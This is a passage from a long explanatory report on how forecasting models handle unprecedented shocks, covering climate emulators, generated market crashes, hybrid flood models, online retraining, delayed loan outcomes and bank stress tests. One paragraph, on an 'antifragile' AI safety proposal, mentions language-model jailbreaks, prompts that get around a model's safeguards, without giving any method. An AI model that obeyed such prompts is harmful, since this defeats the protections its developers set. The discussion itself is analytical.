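
Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. In a test within the simulated climate, a network trained on 40 years' worth of data drawn at random from the whole simulation did better than one trained on 100 consecutive years. But the AI model that produced the simulation had learned from a few decades of real weather. It can recombine what those decades contained, which may be enough for monthly temperatures, but the heatwave experiment is a reason for caution about using such a model for record-breaking events.

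### Learning the simulator's mistakes

A model trained on a simulator also learns the simulator's errors. Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026), in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, tested whether real data could correct them. They first trained an AI model on a coarse climate simulator that produces too little extreme rain, using runs of both the past and a warmer future. They then trained it on more accurate data that covered only 1950–2015. They limited this second stage to 2,500 steps, compared with about 100,000 in the first, so that the model would not lose what it had learned about warming.

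Measurements of the future climate don't exist, so a second, more detailed simulator was used in place of the real world. It simulated a 2080–2100 climate more than 3°C warmer than the one in the second stage of training. The corrected model matched the detailed simulator's distribution of daily rain over land, including the heaviest rain. For each degree of warming, rainfall on the wettest day of the year in the tropics increased by 3% in the coarse simulator, 7.7% in the corrected model and 6.6% in the detailed simulator.

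Even after the correction, the map of where extreme rain would increase most came largely from the coarse simulator, because past data contain little information about that pattern. A planner could get a reasonable estimate of how much heavier tropical downpours will become, but would still be relying mostly on the original simulator to identify which country will see the largest increase.

### Generated market crashes

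The simplest way to make artificial market data is to rearrange real data. *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025) cuts past prices into long blocks and joins them in a new order. This makes it harder for a trading model to memorise one sequence of events, but the rearranged history contains no day worse than the worst day in the real data.

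Choudhary, Orra and Thakur (2025), in *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios*, instead trained a generative model to produce crashes of a chosen severity. They added these simulated crashes to data from 2011–2023 and trained a program to divide money among the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index. They tested it on real prices from January 2024 to July 2025, which include the fall after the US tariff announcements.

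| Method | Total return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with generated crashes | 59.5% | 15.8% |
| Same method without them | 49.4% | 20.3% |
| Classical (Markowitz) portfolio | 24.6% | 11.9% |
| Market index | 17.9% | 16.4% |

The generated crashes apparently raised the return and reduced the largest loss, though the classical portfolio's largest loss was smaller still. The evidence is weak because the test covers only one market and one shock. The paper also describes the tariff crisis as unseen but lists 2025 among the periods whose crash patterns it used. If the generator learned from that crash, information about the outcome leaked into training, and the test is partly a backtest.

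*Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* (Bendatu and Lu, 2026) analyses another problem with generated crashes. Suppose a trading program loses 10% in an imagined crash on a day when real prices rose by 1%. If training then continues from the real next day, the program learns that markets carry on as normal after a crash. Bendatu and Lu therefore also estimate what the next day would have been like if the crash had happened, and train on a mixture of the real and estimated days. Across 31 groups of US shares and funds, they report that return relative to risk improved by up to 76% and the largest loss shrank by up to 53%. However, the method draws its scenarios from past days that resemble the present.

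*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading program trained against a second program. The second program alters economic indicators, such as interest rates, in a generator of synthetic market data to make the trading program lose as much as possible, and the trading program learns to limit its losses. This method reportedly did better than nine others on nine funds and improved profits and risk management during the pandemic. However, the second program can only change the indicators it has been given, and the generator learned from past data how prices respond to them.

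A logistics firm could generate disruptions in the same way by closing ports and factories in a simulated network. Long and colleagues' ordering agents improved after training on simulated supply chains. It is easy to simulate credibly how long a truck takes to go around a closed bridge, but much harder to simulate how many customers will double their orders when they hear about the closure.

### Equations with learned parts

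A hybrid model uses equations for the part of a system that people understand and learns the rest from data. NeuralGCM, the weather model that Hakim and Agrawal used, solves equations for the movement of air and adds learned corrections for processes that its grid is too coarse to represent.

River models are a simpler example. A standard one called HBV treats a river basin as a set of leaking buckets. If a bucket holds 100 millimetres of water and leaks a tenth of it each day, it releases 10 millimetres in a day. If a storm adds 200 millimetres, it releases 30, even if no such storm is on record. In a hybrid, a neural network sets the leak rates from the basin's soil, slope and weather. The equations then track the water, so the hybrid cannot create any.

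*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) found that this structure helped less than one might expect. The researchers trained models on 531 US river basins, using only years whose floods were smaller than the size reached about once in five years, and tested them on years with larger floods. They compared plain HBV, a hybrid, and an LSTM, which is a neural network that carries a memory of past inputs and contains no equations for water.

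The LSTM was the most accurate over the whole test period. The hybrid had slightly lower errors on some of the most extreme floods, but the difference was smaller than the variation from retraining the same model with different random starting weights. For floods that occur less than once a century, all three models had typical errors close to 60%. An equation that is safe to extrapolate in principle can still be too crude. HBV, for example, assumes that outflow rises in proportion to stored water, which may not be true in a record flood.

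In *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) got better results from a more detailed hybrid. For floods that occur less than once in a century, the hybrid's error at the peak was 34% lower than an LSTM's error of 59.4%. It also timed the peak to within about 3 hours, compared with 5.5 for the LSTM. But the two models used different rainfall data, so the equations may not explain all of the improvement.

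In a more informative comparison from the same study, Yang and colleagues removed the part of the model that represents fast runoff, which includes runoff from rain that falls faster than the ground can absorb it. If soil can absorb 15 millimetres an hour, 40 millimetres of rain in one hour sends 25 straight into the river, while the same amount spread over a day sends none. Adding this part back raised the overall score only from 0.706 to 0.710, but it reduced the errors at flood peaks in every class of rarity. Known laws seem to help with extremes when they describe a process that becomes important in extremes, though ordinary test scores may not show which laws do so.

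### Conservation laws and accounting identities

Researchers can also leave the network as it is and restrict its answers. Suppose a depot has 100 pallets and receives 30 more, but a model forecasts that it will ship 150. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss for the 20 pallets that don't exist. A hard constraint changes the model so that it can't forecast more than 130.

Soft constraints, which penalize a model for breaking a limit, are easier to add than hard ones, but the penalty applies only during training. A model may learn to respect the limit on ordinary days and still break it in a crisis. Hard constraints hold for any input, which makes them more attractive for unprecedented events. They could enforce the capacity of a port, for example, or the identity that a bank's assets equal its liabilities plus its capital.

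Such rules exclude impossible forecasts, but many wrong ones remain possible. In the toilet paper example, a store with 133 packs can't sell 200. A model that respects this limit will forecast sales correctly but may still fail to predict that 200 customers want a pack. Likewise, if a bank loses 4 on its loans, its capital falls by 4, but this rule can't be used to predict whether depositors will panic.

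Hard constraints can also make predictions worse if the data are wrong. If a rain gauge records 80 millimetres when 100 fell, a river model that must conserve water can't add the missing 20, while an unconstrained network might learn to compensate. Weather models have a similar problem because ERA5, their usual training data, doesn't strictly conserve mass and energy, as *WIND* (2026) points out.

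*Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) tested hard constraints on a version of the AI model FuXi. The constrained model conserved mass and energy much better and was more stable over repeated steps, but conservation alone did not make its forecasts significantly more accurate. The total mass of the atmosphere is the same whether a hurricane is weak or strong, so conserving it does little to determine a storm's strength.

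Conservation laws are also useful for checking simulated data. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, recommends testing both whether generated floods have realistic statistics and whether they obey the physics of water.

### Wind and pressure in a hurricane

A law that applies inside the storm might be more useful. Above the lowest layer of a hurricane, the pull of low pressure towards the centre roughly balances the forces that push the circling air outwards. Meteorologists call this gradient-wind balance:

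g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

Here V is the speed of the circling wind, r is the distance from the centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The slope is how quickly a surface of constant pressure rises with distance from the centre. At 20 degrees north, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre requires a slope of about 5.4 metres per kilometre. If a forecast has half that slope, the wind should be 35 metres per second, and a forecast that still shows 50 is physically inconsistent.

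Sun and colleagues checked this balance in their cyclone experiment. The Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfied it at all distances. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, typically because the strongest winds were closer to the centre than the pressure pattern implied. The networks trained on the full data forecast the storms' strengthening far better than those trained without strong storms, but violated the balance about as badly.

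Imbalance alone therefore can't explain why the second group failed. The missing storms are the likelier cause. This removes one reason to expect a large benefit from enforcing the balance, though the experiment didn't test this. Sun and colleagues also warn that forcing the winds to obey this rule could make other parts of the forecast less accurate.

Newer models show the reverse pattern. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on the tropical cyclones of 2025. Both models reproduced how wind and pressure vary together, apart from errors in their overall levels, although FGN's training had scored each variable separately. FGN also predicted the track better than the ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of the storms compared. But both AI models underestimated the strongest winds, especially in the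 first days of a forecast. The wind-pressure comparison is a looser test than gradient-wind balance because it uses only the strongest wind and lowest pressure in each forecast storm, but the results suggest that a model can learn a physical relation without being given it and still underestimate extremes.

### What the builders leave out

A simulator has only the kinds of event that its builders thought to include, so it can contain a true black swan only by luck. A supply-chain simulator from 2019 might have had strikes, factory fires and closed ports, but not a month in which most countries shut their shops. Training on a million of its disruptions would have prepared a model for many combinations of strikes and fires, but would not have shown it shop closures on that scale.

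Much of the damage from unprecedented events comes from gray swans, which people know are possible. People in Houston knew about hurricanes before Harvey, but the rainfall record was too short to show how much rain one could bring. Tsao and colleagues note that when the US weather agency included Harvey in its data, its estimate of the city's once-in-a-century daily rainfall rose by more than three inches. Experts had also warned of a pandemic for years before COVID-19. Simulated events could have helped with both, so they are worth using even though they offer no protection against events nobody has imagined.

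How much simulated events help depends on how well the simulator's builders understand the event's consequences. The equations that describe air still hold in a record storm, so a simulated storm can be realistic even if nobody has seen one like it. No equally reliable equations describe how shoppers, lenders or governments behave, and the Lucas critique implies that their past behaviour may be a poor guide to what they will do once policies change.

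In 2019, for example, a bank could have simulated a pandemic. Its simulator would probably have linked mass unemployment to mass defaults, and thousands of simulated pandemics would have made its credit model more confident in the same wrong prediction that real models made in 2020. Simulating some pandemics with payment holidays and some without would have given the model a wider range of losses that better reflected the uncertainty, but only if someone at the bank had thought to include them.

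## Updating models once conditions have changed

A shock soon starts to produce the data that a model lacked. A shop with no sales data from a lockdown, for example, starts collecting it on the first day of one. How much the shop should change its forecasts depends on whether the shock will last, which is rarely clear from the first few days of sales.

### Speed and noise

Exponential smoothing, one of the simplest forecasting methods, corrects each forecast by a share w of its latest error:

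new forecast = old forecast + w × (actual demand − old forecast)

Suppose a store expects to sell 100 packs of toilet paper a week, and demand jumps to 200. The table shows the resulting forecasts if demand stays at 200 and if it returns to 100 after one week.

| Weeks since the jump | Jump lasts, w = 0.2 | Jump lasts, w = 0.6 | One-week spike, w = 0.2 | One-week spike, w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
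| 1 | 120 | 160 | 120 | 160 |
| 2 | 136 | 184 | 116 | 124 |
| 3 | 149 | 194 | 113 | 110 |
| 4 | 159 | 197 | 110 | 104 |

After k weeks, a forecast with weight w has absorbed a share 1 − (1 − w)ᵏ of a lasting jump. (*PEARL* (2026) uses the same formula for a running average of errors that responds when a user's tastes change.) After four weeks, the forecast has absorbed 59% of the jump with a weight of 0.2 and 97% with a weight of 0.6. But the higher weight also makes it react more to a one-week spike, which moves the next forecast by 60 packs instead of 20. After the first week, the store's sales records are identical whether the change is a lasting jump or a one-week spike, so no rule based on sales alone can determine which weight is right.

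Econometricians often leave a complicated model as it is and add its recent errors to its forecasts. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), this removes much of the bias after a lasting change in the level of the quantity being forecast, but makes the forecasts more variable when nothing has changed.

*Position* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging forecasting models by their time to recovery, the number of steps until the error returns to its pre-break average. If the store's usual error is 10 packs, smoothing takes 11 weeks to recover with a weight of 0.2 and three weeks with 0.6. The measure is useful, but it favours models that react strongly to any change, because it ignores the errors they make when no break has happened. A model may also never recover by this standard if demand has become harder for any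 model to predict.

### When the data arrive

The main methods differ in how much of the model they change, and in what they need before they can start.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter data window | The whole model, refitted to recent data | Enough recent outcomes to fit a model |
| Change detection, then retraining | The whole model, after an alarm | Outcomes for the alarm, then more for the retraining |
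| Online learning | All the weights, slightly, at each step | Each outcome soon after the forecast |
| Test-time training | A few weights | Recent inputs, and in some versions outcomes |
| New examples in the input | No weights | Recent cases with outcomes, or the date of the change |

A shop knows its sales the same evening, but lenders wait much longer to learn how their decisions turned out. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides this delay by the time the change in conditions takes. If outcomes take 24 months and the change takes 12, the ratio is 2, and the conditions behind a decision have disappeared before anyone knows its outcome.

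As with Sanderink's share-ranking model, the full errors of long forecasts are known only after a delay. *Look Back, Correct Forward* (2026) therefore also uses the errors of other forecasts, made at different times, whose outcomes are already known. In older experiments on images, *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) found that accuracy always fell as the delay in receiving labels grew, sometimes gradually and sometimes suddenly.

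### Shorter windows and unfinished outcomes

The simplest update is to drop old data, as Instacart did in 2020. Four weeks after a lasting jump in demand, an average of the last 52 weeks reflects only 8% of the jump, while an average of the last four reflects all of it. The shorter average is noisier, though. If weekly demand has a standard deviation of 20 packs, the 52-week average is typically off by about 3 packs when demand is stable, and the four-week average by 10.

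For loans, a short window can be worse than a long one because many of the newest loans' defaults haven't happened yet. Suppose 5% of a year's mortgages will default within seven years, and a quarter of those defaults come in the first two. After two years the bank has seen defaults on only 1.25% of the loans, so they look four times as safe as they are. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) proves that common methods for choosing a window automatically choose too short a window in this situation. The more data these methods have, the more likely they are to detect, correctly, that the newest loans differ from the older ones, and then to discard the older ones and keep the group with the least complete outcomes.

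The remedy is to divide the default rate so far by the share of eventual defaults expected by that age, which in the example gives 1.25% / 0.25 = 5%. Yin and colleagues tested corrections of this kind on US mortgages, training models at the end of each year from 2006 to 2018. The table shows the median error in the predicted default rate for loans from the six most recent years.

| Outcomes used for training | 2006–12 | 2013–18 |
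|---|---|---|
| Defaults seen so far | 66% | 59% |
| Only loans old enough to have final outcomes | 78% | 116% |
| Defaults corrected for the age of the loans | 49% | 26% |
| Eventual outcomes, which no bank had at the time | 3% | 3% |

Models that waited for final outcomes did worst in both periods. Their error after 2012 was above 100%, which is only possible if they overestimated defaults, so they were apparently still predicting defaults at housing-crisis levels.

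The correction helped least during the crisis. It assumes that new loans default on the same timetable as old ones, and a shock can change the timetable. In an example from the paper, new loans default 30% faster than earlier ones, but their seven-year default rate is 10% lower. After two years, the standard correction estimates that the seven-year rate will be 7% higher. The bank could try to estimate the new speed from the loans, but in this example it would need 58 times as much data to estimate the default rate as precisely as if it already knew the speed.

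### Retraining after an alarm or on a schedule

A change-point detector looks for when the data changed. One popular detector, ADWIN, tries every split of a model's recent errors into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain in any split, it raises an alarm and drops the older part.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining triggered by alarms with retraining on a fixed schedule in 3,933 runs. In the main set, a simple classifier made 10,000 predictions on artificial data, and the correct answers began to follow a different rule halfway through. Each policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. In the runs used for calibration, accuracy was about 76% before the change. After a sudden change, accuracy averaged 49% with no retraining, 61% when the ADWIN change detector triggered retraining, 62% when a high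 error rate triggered it, and 70% on the fixed schedule.

The error-rate trigger used most of its allowed retrainings on noise before the change. ADWIN was too conservative, especially when the change was gradual. Slower retraining raised the error-rate trigger's accuracy after a sudden change, from 49% when each retraining took 11 steps to 72% when each took 520. This was because the trigger could not start a new retraining while one was under way, so it still had some left when the change came.

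These results depend heavily on the limit on retrainings and on the change always coming halfway through, when the schedule had half its retrainings left. Still, two studies of real series also found little benefit from alarms. For forecasts of computing capacity, *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between monthly and alarm-based retraining, except on one machine where the monthly schedule did much better. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) found that a trigger for choosing a new type of model did not beat a well-chosen schedule on monthly series. But neither result is about a lockdown, when a monthly schedule could leave the old model in place for four weeks. A retailer doesn't need a detector to know that a lockdown has begun, and can retrain as soon as it has enough new sales data.

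### Learning from every outcome

Online learning updates a model after every outcome, so nobody has to decide when to retrain it. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the latest error, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. Most online methods for time series are variations on this step, according to *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* (2025). When the model is a single number, the step is equivalent to exponential smoothing.

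In Dasari's experiments, the retraining policy made almost no difference when the model was updated online. With online updates and no retraining, accuracy after sudden, gradual and recurring changes averaged 77%, compared with 51% for a model that was never updated. On records from the lender LendingClub, the figures were 72% and 49%.

A real lender could not match the loan result, because the model in the experiment received each loan's outcome immediately after predicting it. A lender would have to wait a year or more for most of those outcomes. The model was also linear, and large neural networks may respond differently to constant small changes. Some published gains from online learning are also inflated because the tests let methods use future outcomes. *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026) points out that several well-known methods did this, for example by updating on the whole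 period of a long forecast before that period was over.

### Adjusting a few weights

Test-time training, also called test-time adaptation, leaves most of the model unchanged. Many networks rescale their internal values by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and offset. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests two small updates to this step. One recalculates the averages and standard deviations from recent inputs. The other adjusts the scales and offsets. In classification tasks, it adjusts them to make the model more confident and its answers more consistent when the inputs change slightly.

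Neither update needs outcomes, so both can start as soon as the inputs change. On the shop's first lockdown day, though, the price was ordinary, so there was no change in the inputs to adapt to. Making a model more confident can also increase its confidence in a wrong answer.

Adjusting the scales and offsets reduced errors when the researchers made a series drift slowly, but sudden changes in its repeating pattern were much harder to handle. In one test of a sudden change, the squared error was about 22 times that of a simple baseline, even with recalculated averages.

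Results on financial markets from 2020 to 2025 were mixed. For a fund that follows the Nasdaq-100 share index, the frozen model correctly predicted the direction of the next day's move 50.3% of the time. Recalculating the averages raised this to 52.5%, while adjusting the scales and offsets lowered it to 46.3%. For a fund that follows the S&P 500, the frozen model was right 50.4% of the time. Recalculating the averages lowered this to 49.8%, and adjusting the scales and offsets raised it to 51.2%. Wu and colleagues recommend recalculating the averages as a safe default, but these accuracies are so close to the 50% expected from guessing that they give little support for either update.

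Other versions of test-time adaptation use outcomes to update the model. Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, update only small modules attached to a forecaster's input and output. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a move towards such limited updates in time-series foundation models, because unrestricted updates can fit noise and damage what the model learned in its original training. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes methods that also learn before a forecast period ends, for example from the first three days of outcomes in a seven-day forecast.

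### New examples in the input

A foundation model can adapt without changing its weights, because it bases each forecast partly on the recent cases in its input. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples in which one linear rule replaced another partway through. In the test, the change came after the twelfth example. Errors fell as examples accumulated, then jumped at the change to almost ten times those of a model with no examples. The models needed several examples of the new rule to recover.

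A version given the date of the change in advance avoided the worst error because it stopped using the old rule when the change came. It was also more accurate before the change, because the other versions had learned that a change would come at some point and their predictions already allowed for one.

Dudley and colleagues then gave an existing foundation model the dates of policy changes that affected infectious diseases in Thailand. This reduced the error by about 25% in forecasts made shortly before a change. The advantage shrank afterwards, as new case counts already reflected the change. A firm could do the same with an announced tariff or lockdown. It would need to know the likely direction of the effect as well as the date, since every version in the Thai test received the direction. Every version also received examples of the other policy changes in the data, including later ones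 that a real forecaster could not have seen.

*EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model, trained on data up to May 2021, across successive variants of COVID-19. Each week until December 2022, the model predicted whether hospitalisations in each US state would rise, fall or stay stable, using five categories. The EpiEvolve system kept the model frozen and stored its past forecasts with the outcomes and a one-sentence explanation of each error. It turned repeated errors into rules, then added the most relevant cases and rules to the model's input.

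In June 2022, for instance, the frozen model predicted stable hospitalisations in Florida, where the BA.5 variant was spreading. EpiEvolve added an earlier case from Florida, a recent one from neighbouring Georgia and a rule about emerging variants. The model then correctly predicted a moderate increase.

| Method | Accuracy, BA.2 period | Accuracy, BA.5 period | Accuracy, BQ.1 period | Average weeks to recover |
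|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 64.2% | 43.1% | 45.6% | 5 |
| Continued training on new outcomes | 62.5% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 5 |
| Frozen model with past cases | 66.3% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 4 |
| EpiEvolve | 68.7% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 2 |

Just after a new variant took over, accuracy averaged about 45% for the frozen model and 58% for EpiEvolve. The last column can mislead because Lu and colleagues counted a method as recovered when it reached its own later average under the new variant. By that definition, the frozen model "recovered" from BA.5 at an accuracy of about 43%. EpiEvolve's default settings were also the best of those tested on the same weeks, so its results may be slightly overstated, but the other settings still clearly beat the frozen model. Outcomes arrived every week in this test, so a lender, which waits longer to learn whether loans are repaid, could not expect the same method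 to recover in two weeks.

### When the old regime returns

A model that has fully adapted to a lockdown will be wrong again when the shops reopen. If the store's forecast has reached 200 packs and demand falls back to 100, the store will have 100 packs too many in the first week. Updating has replaced what the model learned before the lockdown, a problem researchers call forgetting.

Dasari tested this by switching between two rules every 1,000 steps. Models frozen between retrainings were only 56% accurate when retrained on the fixed schedule and 60% accurate when retrained by the error-rate trigger, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even on the loan data, scheduled retraining slightly reduced the accuracy of models that were already learning online, because each new model started from a small set of recent loans.

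Keeping old knowledge available is safer than deleting it. EpiEvolve halves the similarity score of cases from earlier variants and gives old rules less priority, so it can use both again if they become relevant. A retailer could likewise keep its pre-lockdown model and switch back to it on the day of reopening. Old data can even help a model predict under new conditions. When Dudley and colleagues made the second rule almost the reverse of the first, the transformer that was given the date of the change used the old examples to predict under the new rule.

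### Panic, manipulation and feedback

Fast updating is dangerous when the new data are misleading. After a week of panic buying, many households have enough toilet paper and buy less than usual. If the store gives the latest week's data a weight of 0.6, its forecast rises to 160 packs just as demand might fall to 60. Someone can also cause this kind of error deliberately with fake data. If a competitor places 500 false orders in one week and then cancels them, the forecast rises by 300 packs unless the store removes the orders before updating.

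One defence is to limit how far a single week can move the forecast, though this also slows the response to real changes. With a limit of 20 packs, the false orders would do little damage, but the forecast would take four weeks instead of two to cover 80% of a real jump from 100 to 200 packs.

A model's own decisions can also cut off the data that would correct it. Suppose a lender's model learns during a pandemic that 20% of airline workers default, and the lender stops lending to them. Flights resume and the true rate falls to 3%, but the estimate stays at 20% because the lender has no new loans to airline workers. The trading algorithms in *Ex Machina* got stuck in much the same way after a run of defaults. To test the estimate, the lender could approve 100 such applicants at random and expect about 20 defaults if the rate were still 20%, but only about 3 if it had fallen to 3%. The lender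 would risk losing money on those loans, and the full results would take years.

Feedback can also run through the market, as in the bullwhip effect. The faster each firm updates its forecasts after a panic, the larger the swing in orders it passes on to its suppliers.

### Getting better through shocks

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI safety research should aim for systems that improve when something unexpected happens, rather than systems that merely pass a fixed set of tests. They call such systems "antifragile", a word borrowed from Taleb. Their definition compares the results of the best possible course of action with the results of the one that looks best given what people currently believe about the world. A system is antifragile if the average gap between these results shrinks as people update those beliefs, and fragile if it grows.

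Repeated testing is good advice, but the definition is too easy to satisfy. Gaps of 10, 8 and 6 in successive periods give running averages of 10, 9 and 8, which any ordinary learner might achieve without a shock. A gap of 100 in the first period followed by nine periods with no gap also satisfies the definition, because the average falls from 100 to 10, even if the first loss was ruinous.

Jin and Lee also claim that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex systems. They rely on a theorem that, in any setting with at least three states and two steps, one can construct mistaken beliefs that lead to disaster. This shows that disaster is possible. To show that it is inevitable, they would also have to show that people will actually hold such beliefs, which they support only with examples.

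Jin and Lee's strongest example is the language model "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. New ones often appear within days of an update, and most do limited harm, so developers can learn from each. Financial crises are much harder to learn from. At Danielsson's rate of one every 43 years, a bank would go through only two or three a century. Jin and Lee acknowledge that feedback from catastrophes is rare, and that no method is guaranteed to close the gap when conditions change abruptly.

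A firm can benefit from what it learns in a crisis only if it survives. Suppose a firm loses 60 in its first crisis and, having learned from it, would lose only 20 in the next. With capital of 100, it survives both, but with capital of 50, it fails in the first. Its competitors may still benefit from the lesson, and Jin and Lee define improvement for a whole community rather than for each member. But that is little help if the competitors used the same model and failed at the same time.

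Jin and Lee propose practising on failures that people can recover from, in simulations or small trials. This is sensible for shocks that someone can imagine and simulate credibly. For other shocks, a firm has to limit the damage a wrong model can do before there is anything to learn from.

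## Stress tests, fallback rules and supervision

Before a firm relies on a model, it can test the model on a crisis missing from its training data. The usual test instead sets aside a random fifth of the records, trains the model on the rest and measures its errors on that fifth. With daily data, this makes crises look easier to forecast than they are. If one day of a crash lands in the test set, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the day before or the day after is in the training data, so the model has already learned from nearly the same conditions.

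Splitting the data by time removes most of this overlap, but then the score depends on what happened in the test years. A retailer that trained a demand model on sales up to 2017 and tested it on 2018 and 2019 could have got an excellent score a few weeks before the first COVID-19 lockdown, because the test years included nothing like it.

### Withholding a whole crisis

A stricter test is to remove one entire crisis from the training data, evaluate the model on it, and repeat this for every crisis on record. Researchers ran this kind of experiment when they deleted strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. A bank has to remove more than its own records of the crisis, because a model trained without the British data for 2008 could still learn about that year's crisis from the Spanish data. Other tests withhold a region instead. For example, a model trained on Californians had to predict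 incomes in Texas. These tests show whether a model works in a new place, but not whether it will work in a new kind of crisis.

Passing one such test is weak evidence that a model is reliable. The table shows the highest failure rate at which a model would still have a 5% chance of passing every test, assuming crises are independent.

| Withheld crises, all passed | Highest failure rate consistent with the result |
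|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

At Danielsson's rate of one crisis every 43 years, a single country would take more than 2,500 years to have 59 crises. Even that calculation assumes that the next crisis will be of the same general kind as earlier ones. The simulated hedge-fund strategy, for example, had no large daily loss in the crisis of August 1998 but did in the crisis of August 2007.

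Repeated use also wears out a withheld crisis. If a worthless model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a team that tries 20 independent versions has an 88% chance of finding one that passes. US bank regulators made the general point in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), which they have since replaced: "Any single test is rarely sufficient." (The FDIC is the agency that insures US bank deposits.)

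It is hard to keep the 2008 financial crisis out of a commercial language model's training data, but a tester can disguise the crisis. In the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the transcript of a panel discussion, the investor and MIT research fellow Paul Kedrosky describes giving models thinly disguised versions of seven financial turning points, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. He said the models underreacted to the crises and overreacted to trivial events. Recognising the crises should have helped the models, so leakage from the training data probably doesn't explain why they underreacted. But Kedrosky called the work experimental and gave no scores.

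### Starting from the loss

An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario, such as a five-point rise in unemployment, and calculates the loss, while a reverse stress test starts with the loss and looks for a scenario that would cause it. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes an exercise in which 110 banks each had to design a geopolitical crisis that would lower their ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more, by at least 3 percentage points.

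Suppose a bank has 100 of risk-weighted assets and 15 of core capital, and has to find a scenario in which it loses 3. If its model predicts a loss of 0.3 for each extra point of unemployment, unemployment has to rise by 10 points. A second bank has the same assets and capital, but its model predicts a loss of only 0.05 per point, so unemployment has to rise by 60 points. Either the second bank has remarkably safe borrowers or its model barely responds to bad conditions. In an ordinary test with a five-point rise, that bank would have reported a loss of 0.25 and looked very safe.

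The ECB found that the shocks banks needed differed greatly in severity, and it gave the same two explanations. It also found that some models showed losses on loans falling when they should have risen, and that several banks expected little strain on their cash despite the large loss of capital. A bank can look for these faults without knowing what the next crisis will be.

The exercise was milder than its name suggests. In past crises, banking sectors that lost capital typically lost 2.25 to 2.5 points in a year, so a 3-point target is bad by historical standards but not ruinous. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target. The banks also had to come up with the events themselves, and about a quarter included a Middle East conflict that closed the Strait of Hormuz, which did close that year.

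Comparing the banks' rescue plans produced one of the most useful results, which no bank could have discovered from its own stress test. To limit the damage, 59% would suspend or cut dividends, 50% would reduce or stop new business, and 40% would sell loans or other assets. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but if 44 banks try to sell loans in the same month, they may not find buyers at the prices they assumed, and if half of all banks stop lending, some sound borrowers will fail.

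### Adjusting the model by hand

When a bank knows about a risk that its model leaves out, it can add an overlay to the model's estimate. If the model predicts losses of 10 and the bank expects an energy shortage to cause another 3, the bank sets aside 13. The European Central Bank's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reviewed how 51 banks provided for such risks, including inflation, geopolitical conflict and climate change. Overlays accounted for about a quarter of the provisions on loans that borrowers were still repaying normally, with no visible decline since the pandemic. Depending on the risk, 53–76% of the banks used them.

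Another 12–21% relied mainly on older models that account for new risks only through their effect on the whole economy. That can hide large losses. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are exporters and half sell at home. Normally, 2% of each group default. A trade war raises the exporters' default rate to 10% and lowers the others' to 1%, while total output stays the same. The overall default rate is now 5.5%, but a model based only on total output still predicts 2%.

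The ECB considers overlays better than forcing a new risk into a statistical model without enough data, provided that banks calculate them by a sound method. But a third of the banks lacked a sound process and relied too much on subjective judgement. Only 49% let overlays affect, even partly, how they classified loans. Classification matters because accounting rules require a bank to cover only the next year's expected losses on a loan until its risk has risen significantly, and then the losses expected over its whole life. If a loan's expected losses are 1 over the next year and 5 over its whole life, a bank that adds an overlay of 0.5 but leaves the loan in the safer class sets aside 1.5 instead of at least 5.

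Banks with higher profits made larger provisions through overlays, while the provisions calculated by models showed no such link. The ECB takes this as a sign that some banks use overlays to smooth their reported earnings, by setting more aside in good years. The pattern could also arise if more profitable banks took more of the risks that models miss.

Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026) later gave a lower estimate, with overlays at 9% of loan-loss allowances in 2025, down from 10% in 2024. These percentages aren't comparable with the ECB's figure of a quarter, because Forvis Mazars studied 26 large banking groups and appears to count allowances for all loans, including those already in default.

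An overlay needs less data than a model, but somebody has to think of the risk.

### Limits, spare stock and backup models

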